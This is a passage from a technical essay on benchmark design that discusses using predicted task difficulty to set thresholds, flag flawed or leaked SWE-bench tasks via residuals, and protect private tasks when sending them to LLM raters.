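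Dropping tasks without trying them is riskier than using ratings to decide which to try first, because later runs can reveal a wrong rating only if the task is still in the set. If the same designer discarded the 50 tasks that looked easiest, about five of the 50 hardest would be lost. Those tasks, which look easy but prove hard, may be among the most informative.

Predictions are also a poor basis for a capability threshold, such as a rule that a model needs extra safeguards once it solves half of a set of dangerous tasks. What such a rule means depends on how hard the tasks are, and ratings predict the order of difficulty better than the level. With a correlation of r = 0.40 and widely varying pass rates, the typical error for one task is about 27 percentage points, even after correcting any general bias. Averaging over many tasks reduces the random errors but not a bias that affects them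 all. Results from running models are a better basis, but they go out of date quickly. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, the pass rate of frontier models on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### Finding faulty and leaked tasks

After the runs, a designer can use the predictions to look for tasks with something wrong. Krsteski and Meyer calculate a residual for each task:

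residual = observed difficulty − predicted difficulty

The residual is a task's observed difficulty minus its predicted difficulty, both measured in standard deviations within the benchmark. A positive residual means the task was harder than predicted, perhaps because its tests reject correct solutions. A negative one means it was easier, perhaps because models had seen the solution in training.

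They give two examples from SWE-bench Verified, both based on Django, a Python web framework. Both also appear in OpenAI's audit, *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

| Task | Suspected problem | Pass rate | Observed | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-14725 | Missing information | 9.0% | 1.46 | 0.05 | +1.41 |
| django-11451 | Leaked solution | 71.8% | −0.51 | 0.05 | −0.56 |

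The examples illustrate the method, and both residuals have the expected sign, but two cases are too few to validate it. The predictor gave both tasks the same difficulty, so the residuals differ only because the observed results differ. A residual of −0.56 is also not unusual. If the predictions correlate at 0.40 with difficulty and the residuals follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of all tasks would have a residual of −0.56 or lower. About 6%, or roughly 30 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, would have one above +1.41.

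The first task also shows that one residual can combine opposite effects. Its tests require a parameter, edit_only, that the problem statement doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 solved it anyway, and OpenAI found that the model's reasoning included details from Django's release notes, which show when the parameter was introduced. The missing information made the task harder, but the leak made it easier for models that remembered the notes. On another task, the two effects could cancel out and leave a residual near zero.

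A useful audit would also have to beat simpler methods. At least six of OpenAI's engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, so frequent failure was already a good reason to inspect a task. To test whether residuals add anything, engineers could inspect tasks with large residuals alongside tasks with similar pass rates but small residuals, without knowing which were which. OpenAI used more evidence for SWE-bench Pro, where its system flagged likely flaws from models' attempts and records of their failures.

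Mislevy had used residuals in the same way on his fraction questions. The question furthest below its predicted difficulty, after allowing for the expected error, was 1/6 − 1/6, which students can answer without knowing anything about fractions. Another easy question was 4/5 ÷ 4/5. But one addition question was easier than predicted because of a flaw in Mislevy's equation. The question required both finding a common denominator and reducing to lowest terms, and the equation added the full difficulty of each, although students who could do the first could probably do the second. A large residual is therefore a reason to read the task, but the error may be in the predictor.

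### Keeping rated tasks secret

Rating a benchmark's private tasks with a closed LLM, one that runs only on a company's servers, requires sending the tasks to that company. This creates the same risk of a leak as a trial run on the company's model, so the designer needs the same assurances that the company won't keep the data.

Rating an item can expose more of it than a trial run does. In a trial, an agent normally receives the problem and the files it needs, but not the reference solution. Ge and colleagues' best predictors also took the solution and tests as input, and Xiong and colleagues gave their raters the correct answers. If such a prompt leaked into training data, a model could learn the answer along with the question. Krsteski and Meyer's entropy measure also exposes tasks, because it starts from reasoning written by a closed model.

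The safest option is to run open-weight raters on the designer's own computers. On medical exams, this reduced accuracy only slightly with the best open model. A designer can also withhold the solution from a closed rater, which makes its ratings somewhat less accurate. If the benchmark will have a public part and a private part, the designer could divide the drafts between them at random, using open-weight raters on both parts and closed raters only on the public part. The designer could then compare the two kinds of rater on the public part.
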